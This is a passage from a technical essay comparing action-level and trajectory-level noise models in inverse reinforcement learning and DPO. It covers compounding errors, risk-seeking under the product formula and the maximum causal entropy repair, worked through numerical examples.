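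This argument requires each route to have independent random noise, but routes through a grid share most of their streets. Adding a near-copy of an existing route can add up to log(2)/beta, or 0.69 minutes at beta = 1, to the modeled value of the choice, even though it gives the driver almost nothing new. Fosgerau and colleagues reduce this problem with an attribute called link size, which corrects the utilities of overlapping routes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice models, gives other reasons why a recursive model may fail, including habits and memories that the model omits.

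If the noise stands for mistakes, however, the credit seems to be an artifact, because a hiker who learns that the ledge has twenty places to fall has no reason to like it more. Defending the credit would mean claiming that the hiker steps off only when some passing reason to do so outweighs ten units of reward, which implies that nobody ever falls by accident.

Gleave and Toyer also describe the model as a person who maximizes return plus a bonus for randomizing. The soft value of a state is the expected return from there plus 1/beta times the entropy of the possible trajectories. For the hiker at the fork, that is 8.88 + 2.23 = 11.11, which is more than the best trajectory's return of 10 units. Because the bonus is proportional to 1/beta, it implies that people want more variety exactly when they are more careless. Some people enjoy variety, but that connection to carelessness is hard to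 believe.

The credit also depends on a baseline that the learner chooses before seeing any data. Dai and Du note that maximizing entropy is the same as staying as close as possible to a uniform distribution, which here gives every route equal probability. A learner could instead start from a baseline in which the driver divides trips evenly among the roads at each junction. Snoswell and colleagues show that relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a related method, differs from the maximum entropy version only in using a baseline of this kind. With this baseline, the soft value becomes the log of an average instead of the log of a sum, so having many equally good options earns no credit. The driver then enters the grid on 11.9% of trips, the same as under action-level noise. The average travel times in the data do not favor either baseline, so a learner needs some other reason to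 give every route equal weight.

### Language models: whole responses and single tokens

A language model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, so the dynamics are deterministic and the equivalence applies.

Developers often train these models on people's preferences between complete responses. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they adjust the model's token probabilities straight from these comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model first. The original derivation of DPO treats an entire response as a single choice. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the same method one token at a time. In this notation (theirs has beta dividing the reward), the return of a response is

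return = V(prompt) + (1/beta) × Σ log [P(token) / P_ref(token)],

where P is the probability that the trained model gives each token and P_ref is the probability that a reference model gives it. The reference model is usually the same model before preference training. Two responses to the same prompt share the term V(prompt), which cancels when a person compares them, and what remains is the response-level formula.

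The sum has one term per token, so training on whole responses also produces a score for each token. Rafailov and colleagues illustrated this by introducing two errors into a summary of a post about a job offer. They changed the salary from 38 thousand to 250 thousand and turned the entry-level job into a management position. The scores identified both errors, although the model had learned only from judgments of complete summaries. They tested only this one example and called for larger tests.

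The baseline here weights each continuation by how often the reference model would write it, so a large number of mediocre continuations shifts the trained model toward them only if the reference model already produces them often.

Routes through a town meet again at junctions, so one backward pass covers them all, but two different texts never merge into the same state. Blondel and colleagues calculate that the computation needed to find the soft values explicitly grows exponentially with the length of the response. Training on examples avoids this calculation. Blondel and colleagues also show that if a next-token model fits its data perfectly, its probabilities already reflect everything that may follow, even though it picks only one token at a time.

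The equivalence can fail when a model works as an agent and receives replies from outside. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) repeat the derivation for this case and find an additional term. The term sums, over all outside replies, the difference between the value of the state that followed and the average value of the states that could have followed. This difference is zero if the reply depends only on what the agent has done, as when the reply is the output of code the agent ran. Xiong and colleagues therefore omit the term for agents that solve math problems with a code interpreter.

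Replies from a person or another language model are usually somewhat random. Suppose an agent asks a customer a question, and the answer leads to a state worth 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the question is worth 1 on average. If the customer gives the helpful answer, the additional term is +1, and a training method that ignores this term credits the agent for the customer's chance answer. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the trajectory-level formula is biased in such conversations and does not lead to the best behavior. They propose training a separate model of state values to estimate the missing term. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) take another approach to multi-turn training by changing the training objective so that its normalizing sum no longer depends on the current state.

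## How errors grow with the length of a task

Intuitively, errors made step by step pile up over a long task, while errors in choosing a whole course of action do not. Research on imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's behavior, includes a version of this idea. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) says that compounding error is a problem for methods that copy single actions but not for methods that infer a reward, because a reward ranks entire trajectories. *RAIL* (2017) repeats the argument.

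That argument concerns the program's errors, not the errors of the person it learns from. A program that has inferred a reward can plan its way back after a mistake, whichever noise model it used for the inference. Whether trajectory-level noise makes the modeled person more reliable on long tasks depends on the task. Five small tasks illustrate this, all with beta set to 5 and deterministic outcomes for every action.

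### A chain in which any step can fail

Suppose a task takes T steps, and at each step the person can choose the right action or a wrong one that ends the task. Finishing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0.

Under action-level noise, the right step has a Q\* of 1 at every point in the task, and the wrong step has a Q\* of 0. The person takes the right step with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−5)), or 99.33%, and finishes a task of T steps with probability 0.9933^T. That is 93.5% for ten steps, 51.1% for a hundred and 0.12% for a thousand.

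The chain has T + 1 trajectories. Under trajectory-level noise, the successful one has a weight of exp(5) = 148.4, and each of the T ways to fail, one for each step, has a weight of 1. The person therefore finishes with probability 148.4 / (148.4 + T), which is 93.7% for ten steps, 59.7% for a hundred and 12.9% for a thousand.

The intuition is right about the direction here, but both models predict frequent failure from about the same length. The chance of finishing falls to one half at 103 steps under action-level noise and at 148 under trajectory-level noise. The models differ more beyond those lengths. The chance halves again with every further 103 steps under action-level noise, whereas under trajectory-level noise a very long chain has to double in length for the chance to halve.

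In the step-by-step version of the trajectory-level model, a person with m steps left fails at the next one with probability 1 / (148.4 + m). That is 0.09% at the start of a thousand-step chain and 0.67% at its last step. The extra reliability comes from the early steps, where the person is more careful because the soft value includes credit for the hundreds of later places to fail, as it did on the ledge.

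### When a mistake doesn't end the task

Now suppose that after a wrong step, the person still chooses between two moves at every remaining step, but neither move affects the reward. A student who makes an error early in a calculation and carries on to the end of the page is in a similar position.

Action-level noise gives the same result as before, because the wrong step still has a Q\* of 0. Under trajectory-level noise, the number of ways to fail grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In a ten-step chain, a mistake at the first step can continue in 512 ways, a mistake at the second in 256, and so on, for a total of 1,023. The chance of finishing a T-step chain is exp(beta) / (exp(beta) + 2ᵀ − 1), which is 12.7% for ten steps, compared with 93.5% under action-level noise. For twenty steps, the chances are 0.014% and 87.4%.

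This reverses the intuition, although the task is no harder than before. A person with trajectory-level noise needs a beta of about 0.69 × T to finish half the time, whereas a beta of log T was enough in the plain chain. The prediction also depends on how the modeler counts outcomes. If the modeler groups all wandering into a single outcome called "lost", the chance of finishing ten steps goes back up to 93.7%.

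Changing the baseline removes this dependence. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) lowers a route's utility at each junction by a multiple of the log of the number of roads leading out. At full strength, this is equivalent to a baseline in which a person picks uniformly at random at every step. However, the plain chain and the chain with wandering then both get the lower prediction, a 12.7% chance of completing ten steps. The prediction is low because a person moving at random would complete the plain chain only once in 1,024 attempts, so the baseline gives the successful trajectory a small starting weight.

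### Unrelated choices and short menus

A clerk files T forms, and each can go into a right or a wrong box, with a difference of 1 in reward. No form affects any other, so the return is a sum of separate terms. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials:

exp(beta × (r₁ + r₂ + … )) = exp(beta × r₁) × exp(beta × r₂) × …

A softmax over all possible sequences of filings therefore splits into one softmax per form, so the trajectory-level and action-level models coincide here. The *shortfall* is the best achievable expected return minus the modeled person's expected return. Under either model, each form adds 0.0067 to the shortfall, which comes to 0.067 for ten forms and 6.7 for a thousand.

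At the opposite extreme, a person picks one of K complete plans at the outset and makes no further decisions, like a traveler who boards one of ten trains. The models coincide here too, because there is only one decision and the Q\* of each option is the return of its plan. The shortfall is at most log(K) / beta, however long the plans are. For ten trains and beta = 5, that is 0.46.

Whole-trajectory noise stays bounded in this case because there are few options to choose from. But the trajectory-level formula makes every possible trajectory an option, and in most tasks the number of trajectories grows with length. People who expect the noise to stay bounded may be thinking of cases with few options.

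### Loops

In the fifth task, a driver passes through T junctions on the way to a destination. At each junction, k different loops lead back to the same place, and each loop costs c. Let

x = k × exp(−beta × c).

Here x is the combined weight of the loops relative to driving on. Under action-level noise, the driver loops with probability x / (1 + x) at every visit to the junction, and so makes x loops on average. Under trajectory-level noise, the kⁿ ways to make n loops have a total relative weight of xⁿ, so the average is x / (1 − x).

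With two loops that cost 0.2 each, x is 0.736, and the driver makes an average of 0.74 loops per junction under action-level noise and 2.78 under trajectory-level noise. Adding a third loop of the same cost raises x to 1.10. Under action-level noise, the average rises to 1.10 loops. Under trajectory-level noise, the normalizing sum becomes infinite, as it did with the three one-minute loops earlier, so the model no longer defines probabilities.

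As Ziebart and colleagues point out, the sum always converges when the horizon is finite or the learner discounts later rewards. The action-level model is more robust because it needs only a Q\*, which exists here as long as no loop earns a positive total reward. Zimmermann and Frejinger give the equivalent condition for a shortest route to exist. For trajectory-level noise, loops must also lose enough reward to outweigh their number.

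Oyama (2022), in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*, gives a general test for whether the model has a solution. It uses a matrix of the weights of all direct moves between states. The model has a solution if the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. In the task above, the radius is x. Oyama also cites a simpler condition from Mai and Frejinger, which is sufficient but not necessary, that the weights of the moves out of each state sum to less than 1. In a street grid where each junction has four roads out that take equally long to drive, including the one the driver arrived on, this condition requires beta × c to exceed log 4, or 1.39. At a beta of 1 per minute, a block would have to take more than 1.39 minutes to drive to meet it.

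Even a learner that fits the model to completed trips may try rewards with an infinite sum during its search. Tran, Mai and Ha (2025), in *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models*, describe how the computed values then diverge or become undefined, which can make the estimation fail. They solve this by searching for the preferences and the values together, as a single convex optimization problem. Earlier researchers often used only unpleasant features of roads, such as travel time, and added a large fixed penalty for U-turns. Oyama points out that neither measure guarantees a solution, and that leaving out pleasant features is a real loss in studies of where people like to walk.

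Other remedies restrict which trajectories the model includes. Oyama limits the number of choices in a trip, and could then estimate how much pedestrians like greenery along a street, which was not possible with the unrestricted model. Ziebart and colleagues compared the taxi drivers' routes only with a fixed class of reasonably good routes, partly to limit cycles. Tran, Mai and Hoang (2025), in *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis*, exclude routes that miss a deadline or use too much energy.

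A limit on route length makes the sum finite, but the predicted behavior may still not be sensible. If the driver with three loops can make at most 100 laps at a junction, the trajectory-level model predicts an average of 90. Each extra lap triples the number of possible routes but reduces the probability of each one by less than a factor of three, so most of the probability is on routes close to the limit. The prediction then depends more on the limit than on the driver's preferences.

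Both noise models give every route some probability, even absurd ones. In *Perturbed utility Markovian traffic equilibrium*, Yao and Zhang (2026) criticize logit-type traffic models for assigning some drivers to unreasonably long detours. They replace the softmax with a family of choice rules, some of which give a sufficiently bad road a probability of exactly zero.

The table covers the five tasks, and each cell lists the results for T = 10, 100 and 1,000, in that order. In the last row, T is the number of junctions, because each loop adds a decision.

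| Task | Quantity | Action-level noise | Trajectory-level noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, a mistake ends it | Chance of finishing | 93.5%, 51.1%, 0.12% | 93.7%, 59.7%, 12.9% |
| Chain, a mistake leads to wandering | Chance of finishing | 93.5%, 51.1%, 0.12% | 12.7%, then practically zero |
| Unrelated choices | Shortfall | 0.067, 0.67, 6.7 | 0.067, 0.67, 6.7 |
| Menu of ten plans | Shortfall | At most 0.46 at any length | At most 0.46 at any length |
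| Two loops of cost 0.2 per junction | Loops per trip | 7.4, 74, 736 | 28, 278, 2,784 |

### How large the shortfall can get

For trajectory-level noise, the limit follows from two facts about the soft value of the starting state. It equals the expected return plus 1/beta times the entropy of the trajectories. It is also at least as large as the best trajectory's return, because the best trajectory is one of the terms in the log-sum-exp. The shortfall therefore cannot exceed the entropy divided by beta. The entropy of N trajectories is at most log N, so

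shortfall ≤ log(N) / beta.

For action-level noise, imagine someone who chooses noisily for the first t steps and perfectly afterwards. If one more step becomes noisy, the expected loss is the gap between the best Q\* at that step and the Q\* of the action taken. Adding up these losses from the first step to the last gives

shortfall = Σ expected value of [max Q\*(sₜ, a) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)],

where the sum is over the T steps, and the states are those that the noisy person actually reaches. Researchers call this the performance difference lemma. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use the same step-by-step replacement in one of their proofs. Each term is the shortfall of a single softmax over the available actions. If there are |A| of them, the term is at most log|A| / beta, and therefore

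shortfall ≤ T × log|A| / beta.

The two limits are the same when every sequence of actions is possible, because N is then |A|ᵀ and log N is T × log|A|. They differ when mistakes cut a task short. The plain chain with a thousand steps has 1,001 trajectories instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the trajectory-level limit is 1.38 and the action-level limit is 139. Neither limit is very informative here, because the prize is only 1. The models can also predict different behavior when the limits are equal. The chain with wandering has exactly 2ᵀ trajectories, yet the two models' predictions for it are completely different.

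The worst-case expected loss can be larger with trajectory-level noise than with action-level noise. A person who chooses between two options by softmax rarely makes a large error, and a small error does little damage, so the expected loss is largest when the difference between the options is moderate. At beta = 5, it peaks at 0.056, when the options differ by 0.26. Over a hundred two-way choices, the expected loss from action-level noise is therefore at most 5.6.

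Suppose a person knows the combination to a lock with a hundred two-way settings. The correct combination earns a reward of 13 units, any other earns nothing, and the lock doesn't respond until all hundred settings are made. Under action-level noise, the gap in value between the right and wrong setting is 13 units at every step until the first error, so the person practically always opens the lock. Under trajectory-level noise, the person chooses among whole sequences, about 10³⁰ of which are wrong. The person opens the lock 1.3% of the time and loses 12.8 of the 13 units on average.

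### Errors that ignore the stakes

Much of the concern about compounding errors comes from slips that occur at a fixed rate, whatever the stakes. Suppose a task has T steps, and each correct step earns a reward of 1 until the first mistake, after which no step earns anything. A person who errs at a fixed rate ε makes the first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and loses the remaining T − t + 1 units of reward. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally shows that the expected loss is at most on the order of εT², and never more than T.

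If ε is 0.67%, the action-level error rate in the plain chain, the shortfall is 0.36 units for ten steps, 27 for a hundred, and 852 out of a possible 1,000 for a thousand. Lengthening the task from ten steps to a hundred makes the shortfall 76 times as large.

Softmax noise has no such effect in the same task. A wrong step with m steps left loses m units, so a person with action-level noise takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(5m)). Only the last step has an appreciable risk of error. The shortfall is about 0.0068 at every length, and trajectory-level noise gives the same figure. Softmax errors compounded in the plain chain because the prize stayed at 1 while the chances to lose it increased. Here the stakes grow with the number of steps left, which makes the modeled person less likely to take a wrong step early in the task.

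Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, brought the quadratic pattern into imitation learning. A program that errs at a rate ε in the situations the expert encounters may end up in situations the expert never encountered, where it hasn't learned what to do. Its performance can then fall short of the expert's by an amount that grows as εT². Ross and colleagues cite an earlier example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If the program errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, it makes about 29 mistakes in 100 items when it has to use its own previous prediction instead. After one error, its predictions stay wrong until another error happens to correct them.

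Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, as in steering. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, in a constructed example, a small difference between two courses grows by at least one sixteenth per step, up to a ceiling. A hundred steps at that rate would multiply the difference by more than 400.

How much errors compound depends largely on whether a mistake can be undone. Ross and colleagues define u as the most loss a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They prove that a program with an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself has an extra loss of at most uTε. For the clerk, u is 1 because a misfiled form does not affect the next one, so the loss is linear in T. In the task where one mistake ends all earnings, u is T, so the limit is quadratic again. To keep ε low, their DAgger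 method trains the program on the expert's choices in the situations the program reaches.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that errors compound less than researchers had thought when a program copies an expert. The expected loss is at most the probability that the program departs from the expert anywhere along a trajectory, times R, the range of possible returns. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the program is trained to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, this probability falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. It doesn't depend on the length of the task if the program uses the same rules at every step. The loss then doesn't grow with length if R is fixed, and grows linearly if each step can earn up to 1. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the loss still grows quadratically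 if the program must learn separate rules for each step.

Foster and colleagues tested the fixed-range case with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *BeamRider*. They varied the length of the task and rescaled the rewards to keep their range the same. For a given number of demonstrations, a longer task did not change the program's loss for the robot and slightly reduced it in the game.

The quadratic pattern can still appear in models of people, because these results describe a program that gets more information from longer demonstrations, while a person in a noise model has a fixed error rate or a fixed beta. The more favorable results also assume an expert who does not act at random. People in both Boltzmann models do act at random, and Foster and colleagues prove that with such experts the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. The growth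 is linear if single actions have limited consequences, as they do for the clerk.

### Predicting long tasks from short ones

On a short task, the two noise models can be indistinguishable. If people finish the ten-step plain chain 90% of the time, the action-level model fits this with a beta of 4.55 and the trajectory-level model with 4.50. A researcher could then keep these values and lengthen the chain.

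| Steps | Action-level prediction | Trajectory-level prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (fitted) | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 34.9% | 47.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | 8.3% |

Fifty attempts at a thousand-step task would be enough to tell the models apart. The trajectory-level model predicts about four successes, with a 1.3% probability of none. Under the action-level model, the probability of at least one success is about 1 in 750.

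The researcher could also keep the chain at ten steps and change only what follows a mistake. If people who make a mistake have to wander until the ten steps are over, instead of stopping at once, the action-level model still predicts that 90% of people complete the chain, while the trajectory-level model predicts 8.1%.

A thousand-step task may tire people or give them practice, and either would change their error rate along the way. Fatigue could be mistaken for trajectory-level noise, because both make errors more frequent toward the end. Comparing error rates on the first step avoids this problem, because no one has had time to get tired. Under action-level noise, people who know the length of the chain get the first step wrong about 1% of the time, whether the chain has ten steps or a thousand. Under trajectory-level noise, they get it wrong 1% of the time in the short chain and 0.09%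 of the time in the long one.

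## Random outcomes: how trajectory-level noise becomes risk-seeking, and the causal entropy repair

A traveler can take a sure route to a goal or try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and into a pit otherwise. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −100 for falling into the pit. Gleave and Toyer call this task RiskyPath. They simplified it from an example in Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*.

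The task has three trajectories. The sure route and the lucky shortcut each have a return of 1, and the unlucky shortcut, which ends in the pit, has a return of −100. At beta = 1, weighting trajectories by exp(beta × return) gives the sure route and the lucky shortcut a probability of 50% each, and the unlucky shortcut a probability of almost zero. No traveler could produce these probabilities, because anyone who takes the shortcut falls into the pit about half the time.

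The obvious correction is to multiply each trajectory's weight by the probability of the random outcomes along it:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(beta × return) × product of P(next state | state, action)

Ziebart and colleagues used this *product formula* for random outcomes in 2008. It halves the weight of the lucky shortcut, so the traveler takes the shortcut one time in three, even though its expected return is −49.5, 50.5 units worse than the sure route's. Under action-level noise, the traveler would take it about once in 10²² trips.

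If the penalty for falling rises from 100 units to a million, the product formula still sends the traveler down the shortcut a third of the time. The same is true at any beta above about 0.1, so a careful traveler gambles as often as a fairly careless one. Gleave and Toyer discount later rewards, which makes the problem worse. The sure route takes one more step, so heavy enough discounting makes the shortcut the more likely choice, although the sure route always has the higher expected return.

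### The price of good luck

When outcomes are certain, the weight of an action is exp(beta × reward) times the weight of the state it leads to. Under the product formula, the weight of the next state becomes an average over the possible next states. Taking the log and dividing by beta gives the value of an action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/beta) × log E[exp(beta × V(s′))]

An ordinary planner would use

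Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)].

Here E is the average over next states s′, weighted by their true probabilities. Both rules use this average, but the product formula applies it to exponentials. An exponential rises ever more steeply, so the best outcomes dominate the average, and a single very good outcome can outweigh likelier ones that are terrible. The result is never lower than the ordinary average. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) derives the same rule and calls the resulting values optimistic.

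Gleave and Toyer explain the effect by moving the transition probabilities into the exponent:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(beta × [return − (1/beta) × Σ log(1 / P(next state | state, action))])

The modeled person can in effect choose any possible outcome, with a penalty of log(1/p) / beta for an outcome with probability p. At beta = 1, the penalty is 0.69 units for a coin landing the right way up, 6.9 for a one-in-a-thousand event, and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million event. In RiskyPath, the traveler takes the 0.69 penalty to make the shortcut work, which leaves the shortcut worth 0.31. The depth of the pit makes no difference because the traveler has in effect chosen not to fall in.

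The product formula penalizes rare events far too little. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 unit and offers a one-in-a-million chance of a prize worth 20. Buying it loses almost 1 unit on average, and a person with action-level noise and a beta of 1 buys it 26.9% of the time. Under the product formula, the person values the ticket at 5.2 units after subtracting its price and buys it 99.4% of the time. The formula also assigns a probability of 99.2% to the trajectory in which the person buys the ticket and wins. Gleave and Toyer point out that no way of choosing actions can make a trajectory more likely than the chance events in it, so the probability here can be at most one in a million.

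### More careful, and more reckless

For small values of beta, a simple approximation shows how the taste for risk depends on it. Write V as its mean m plus a deviation d. Then E[exp(beta × V)] is exp(beta × m) times roughly 1 + beta² × E[d²] / 2, because the deviations average to zero. Taking the log and dividing by beta gives

(1/beta) × log E[exp(beta × V)] ≈ mean of V + (beta/2) × variance of V.

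So the modeled person likes variance, and likes it more as beta rises.

Crossing the drawbridge in the small town has a reward of −1 on three mornings out of four and −5 on the fourth, so the mean is −2 and the variance is 3. At beta = 0.1 the approximation gives −1.85, and the exact value is −1.86. The approximation fails at beta = 1, where it gives −0.5, better than the best possible crossing, and the exact value is −1.28. At beta = 5 the exact value is −1.06, close to the −1 it would be if the bridge were never up.

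This undermines the meaning of beta. In the other models, a higher beta means less noise, and in the limit the person behaves optimally. Under the product formula, the penalty for relying on luck falls to zero as beta grows, so in the limit the person plans for the best case. For example, suppose the shortcut in RiskyPath, when it works, leads to a slightly better goal with a reward of 2. Its expected return is then −49, still 50 units below the sure route's.

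| Beta | Takes the shortcut, product formula | Takes the shortcut, action-level noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40.7% | 37.8% |
| 0.1 | 35.6% | 0.67% |
| 1 | 57.6% | About 2 in 10²² |
| 5 | 98.7% | Practically never |

### A person who can bend the odds

Levine's derivation shows where the optimism comes from. It adds to each step a yes-or-no variable that marks the step as "optimal", with a probability equal to the exponential of its reward. To plan, one supposes that every step turned out to be optimal and asks which actions the person probably took. With deterministic dynamics this works well. With random outcomes, the supposition also changes the odds of the outcomes:

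P(next state | state, action, all steps optimal) ∝ P(next state | state, action) × exp(beta × V(next state))

For a driver who takes the drawbridge at beta = 1, this cuts the probability of a raised bridge from 25% to 0.6%. Someone who hears that the trip went well should infer that the bridge was probably down, but it is a mistake to plan with the lower probability, because the driver's preference for a good trip has no effect on the bridge.

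Levine describes the modeled agent as having some control over the dynamics and incurring a penalty for departing from the true odds. The drawbridge example fits this description. With the altered odds, crossing takes 1.02 units of time on average, and the penalty for altering them is 0.26. These add up to the 1.28 units that the product formula gives for the crossing.

The false odds are in the *joint distribution* over actions and outcomes. A modeler can avoid using them directly by taking only the action probabilities from that distribution and drawing outcomes from the true dynamics. The 2008 algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues does this, using the product formula in its backward pass and the true transition probabilities in its forward pass.

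The two versions give quite different pictures of the small town, again at beta = 1:

| | Joint distribution | Same action probabilities, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Main road, bridge down | 59.6% | 45.0% |
| Main road, bridge up | 0.4% | 15.0% |
| Main road, then ring road | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Back street | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Average travel time | 2.52 | 3.11 |

The right-hand column describes a driver who could exist, one who meets a raised bridge as often as anyone else but chooses as if the bridge were almost always down. In RiskyPath, the same step produces a traveler who falls into the pit on one trip in six and has an expected return of −15.8.

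The difference also affects fitting. Maximizing the likelihood of the product formula requires comparing the average features of real trips with those of the joint distribution. The 2008 algorithm instead compares them with averages from the right-hand column. So when outcomes are random, it doesn't maximize the likelihood of the formula it starts from, although it does search for behavior that a real driver could produce.

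### The exact mixture that the product formula replaced

Ziebart and colleagues offered the product formula as an approximation. Their starting point was to imagine that chance has settled every random event in advance. An *outcome sample* lists the next state for every action in every state, so within one sample the dynamics are deterministic and the usual formula applies. They then averaged over the samples:

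P(trajectory) = Σ P(sample) × exp(beta × return) / Z(sample)

The sum covers only the samples in which the trajectory can happen, and Z(sample) is the total weight of all trajectories possible in that sample.

This sum is usually too large to compute. With a hundred actions that each have two possible results, there are 2¹⁰⁰ samples. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that randomness has "a limited effect on behavior" and that Z is the same for every sample. A constant Z can move outside the sum, which leaves exp(beta × return) times the total probability of the samples that allow the trajectory. That total is the product of the trajectory's transition probabilities.

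The assumption fails when a random event changes what a person would want to do. In RiskyPath, Z is 5.44 if the shortcut leads to the goal and 2.72 if it leads to the pit. In the small town, Z is 0.203 with the bridge down and 0.071 with it up. The approximation is safe when chance hardly matters, but in those cases there is little risk to model. The Pittsburgh taxi study doesn't test the approximation, because Ziebart and colleagues treated the road network as deterministic.

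Unlimited computing power would not have solved the problem, because even the exact mixture implies that the RiskyPath traveler knows how each gamble will turn out before choosing. The traveler takes the shortcut half the time when it leads to the goal and almost never when it leads to the pit. As a result, the traveler takes the shortcut on 25% of all trips and almost never falls. The approximation raises that share to a third.

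### The repair: condition only on what has already happened

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, identified this as the fault. Standard maximum entropy methods for predicting a sequence of actions treat the accompanying states as information available from the beginning. But a person who acts under uncertainty learns each state only after taking the action before it. Their solution uses *causal conditioning*, which differs from ordinary conditioning in one detail:

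Ordinary: P(actions | states) = product of P(aₜ | all states, earlier actions)

Causal: P(actions ‖ states) = product of P(aₜ | states up to time t, earlier actions)

*Causal entropy* is the uncertainty about each action given only what the person knows at that moment, summed over the steps. The *maximum causal entropy model* maximizes this sum while matching the average features of the demonstrations. It keeps the transition probabilities fixed rather than adjusting them to improve the match.

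Causal entropy is one of two parts of a trajectory's total entropy:

entropy of trajectories = entropy of the random outcomes + causal entropy

If a modeler held the dynamics fixed but maximized the total, the modeled person would get a bonus for any action with an uncertain result, even if the result was trivial. Suppose two equally fast roads lead to work, and one passes a fountain that runs on half of all mornings. At beta = 1, the uncertainty about the fountain would add 0.69 units to that road's value, and the driver would take it two-thirds of the time.

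This fault differs from optimism about the odds, although the two are easy to confuse. Under the product formula, the driver takes each road half the time because the fountain's two states each have half the weight. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues discuss both faults in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018). They derive the log-probability term from the product formula and call it one of the main theoretical drawbacks of the 2008 method. They explain that causal entropy removes the bonus for random outcomes.

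The solution is soft value iteration with an ordinary average over next states:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

The soft value V is still the log-sum-exp over the available actions, and the person still chooses among them by softmax.

The product formula averages the weights of the possible outcomes and then takes the log, while the maximum causal entropy model takes the log of each weight and then averages. As beta grows, the log-sum-exp in the causal model approaches a maximum, and the modeled person approaches optimal behavior. Levine derives the same equations by holding the dynamics fixed and finding, among the distributions a person could produce through actions alone, the one closest to the optimistic distribution.

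Here is how the models compare at beta = 1:

| Model | Takes the shortcut in RiskyPath | Takes the main road toward the drawbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mixture over outcome samples | 25% | 64.0% |
| Product formula | 33.3% | 70.8% |
| Maximum causal entropy | About 1 in 10²² | 57.8% |
| Action-level noise | About 1 in 10²² | 50.0% |

It is also possible to write the repaired model as a distribution over trajectories. Multiplying its action probabilities by the transition probabilities gives

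P(trajectory) = exp(beta × [return − luck − V(s₀)]) × product of P(next state | state, action),

where luck is the sum over steps of V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)], the value of the state that followed minus the average value of the states that could have followed. (Xiong and colleagues found the same difference in their work on language models that hold conversations.) In RiskyPath, the lucky traveler has a return of 1 and luck of 50.5, while the unlucky one has a return of −100 and luck of −50.5. Both come out at −49.5, the expected return of the shortcut. The model judges a trajectory by what the person chose and ignores how the gamble turned out.

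Ziebart and colleagues also prove that the 2010 model keeps the worst-case guarantee of maximum entropy forecasts when the forecaster learns the states one at a time. They say that the guarantee does not hold for methods that maximize a different entropy and then average out the future states.

Their experiment with a simulated helicopter is weaker evidence for the repair. They generated five imperfect hovering flights of 100 steps each and learned a cost function from them. A controller based on maximum margin planning did badly, because no optimal flight under any cost function matched the demonstrations. The controller based on causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrated flights. But the comparison did not include the 2008 method. The simulator also had linear dynamics and quadratic costs, so the size of the random disturbances did not affect the causal model's action probabilities.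 The experiment therefore shows that the model copes with imperfect demonstrations, but does not test whether it corrects risk-seeking.

### What the repair leaves in place

Because the soft value stays the same, the modeled person still gets credit for each additional continuation. When outcomes are certain, the repair changes nothing, so the driver choosing between the expressway and the grid of side streets still enters the grid on 90.5% of trips.

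When outcomes are random, the repair changes how the credit is averaged. Suppose a police officer sends drivers at random either into that grid, with its 70 equally long routes, or onto a single street that takes just as long. At beta = 1, the product formula takes the log of the average number of routes, 35.5, which gives a credit of 3.57 minutes. The maximum causal entropy model averages log 70 and log 1, which gives a credit of 2.12 minutes. Action-level noise gives no credit in either case. This is also why the last two rows of the table above differ for the drawbridge. Both models value the crossing at −2, but the causal model adds 0.31 for the option of taking the ring road.

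The causal entropy repair makes it easier to model tasks that never end. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024), in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games*, explain that the classical approach does not work for these tasks because a distribution over infinitely long paths is generally not well defined. They maximize a causal entropy in which later choices count for less, and apply this method to very large crowds in which each person responds to the average behavior of everyone else.

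### Where the older form survives

Some widely used methods still depend on deterministic dynamics. Gleave and Toyer name two that learn rewards with neural networks. *Guided cost learning* estimates the normalizing sum Z from sampled trajectories, weighting each by exp(return) divided by the probability of sampling it. A programmer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can divide only by the action probabilities, so the transition probabilities remain in the estimate and the method fits the product formula. *Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* trains a network to tell demonstrated actions from generated ones and derives the reward from that network. The method can be derived from causal entropy, but Gleave and Toyer note that many of its main results hold only for deterministic dynamics.

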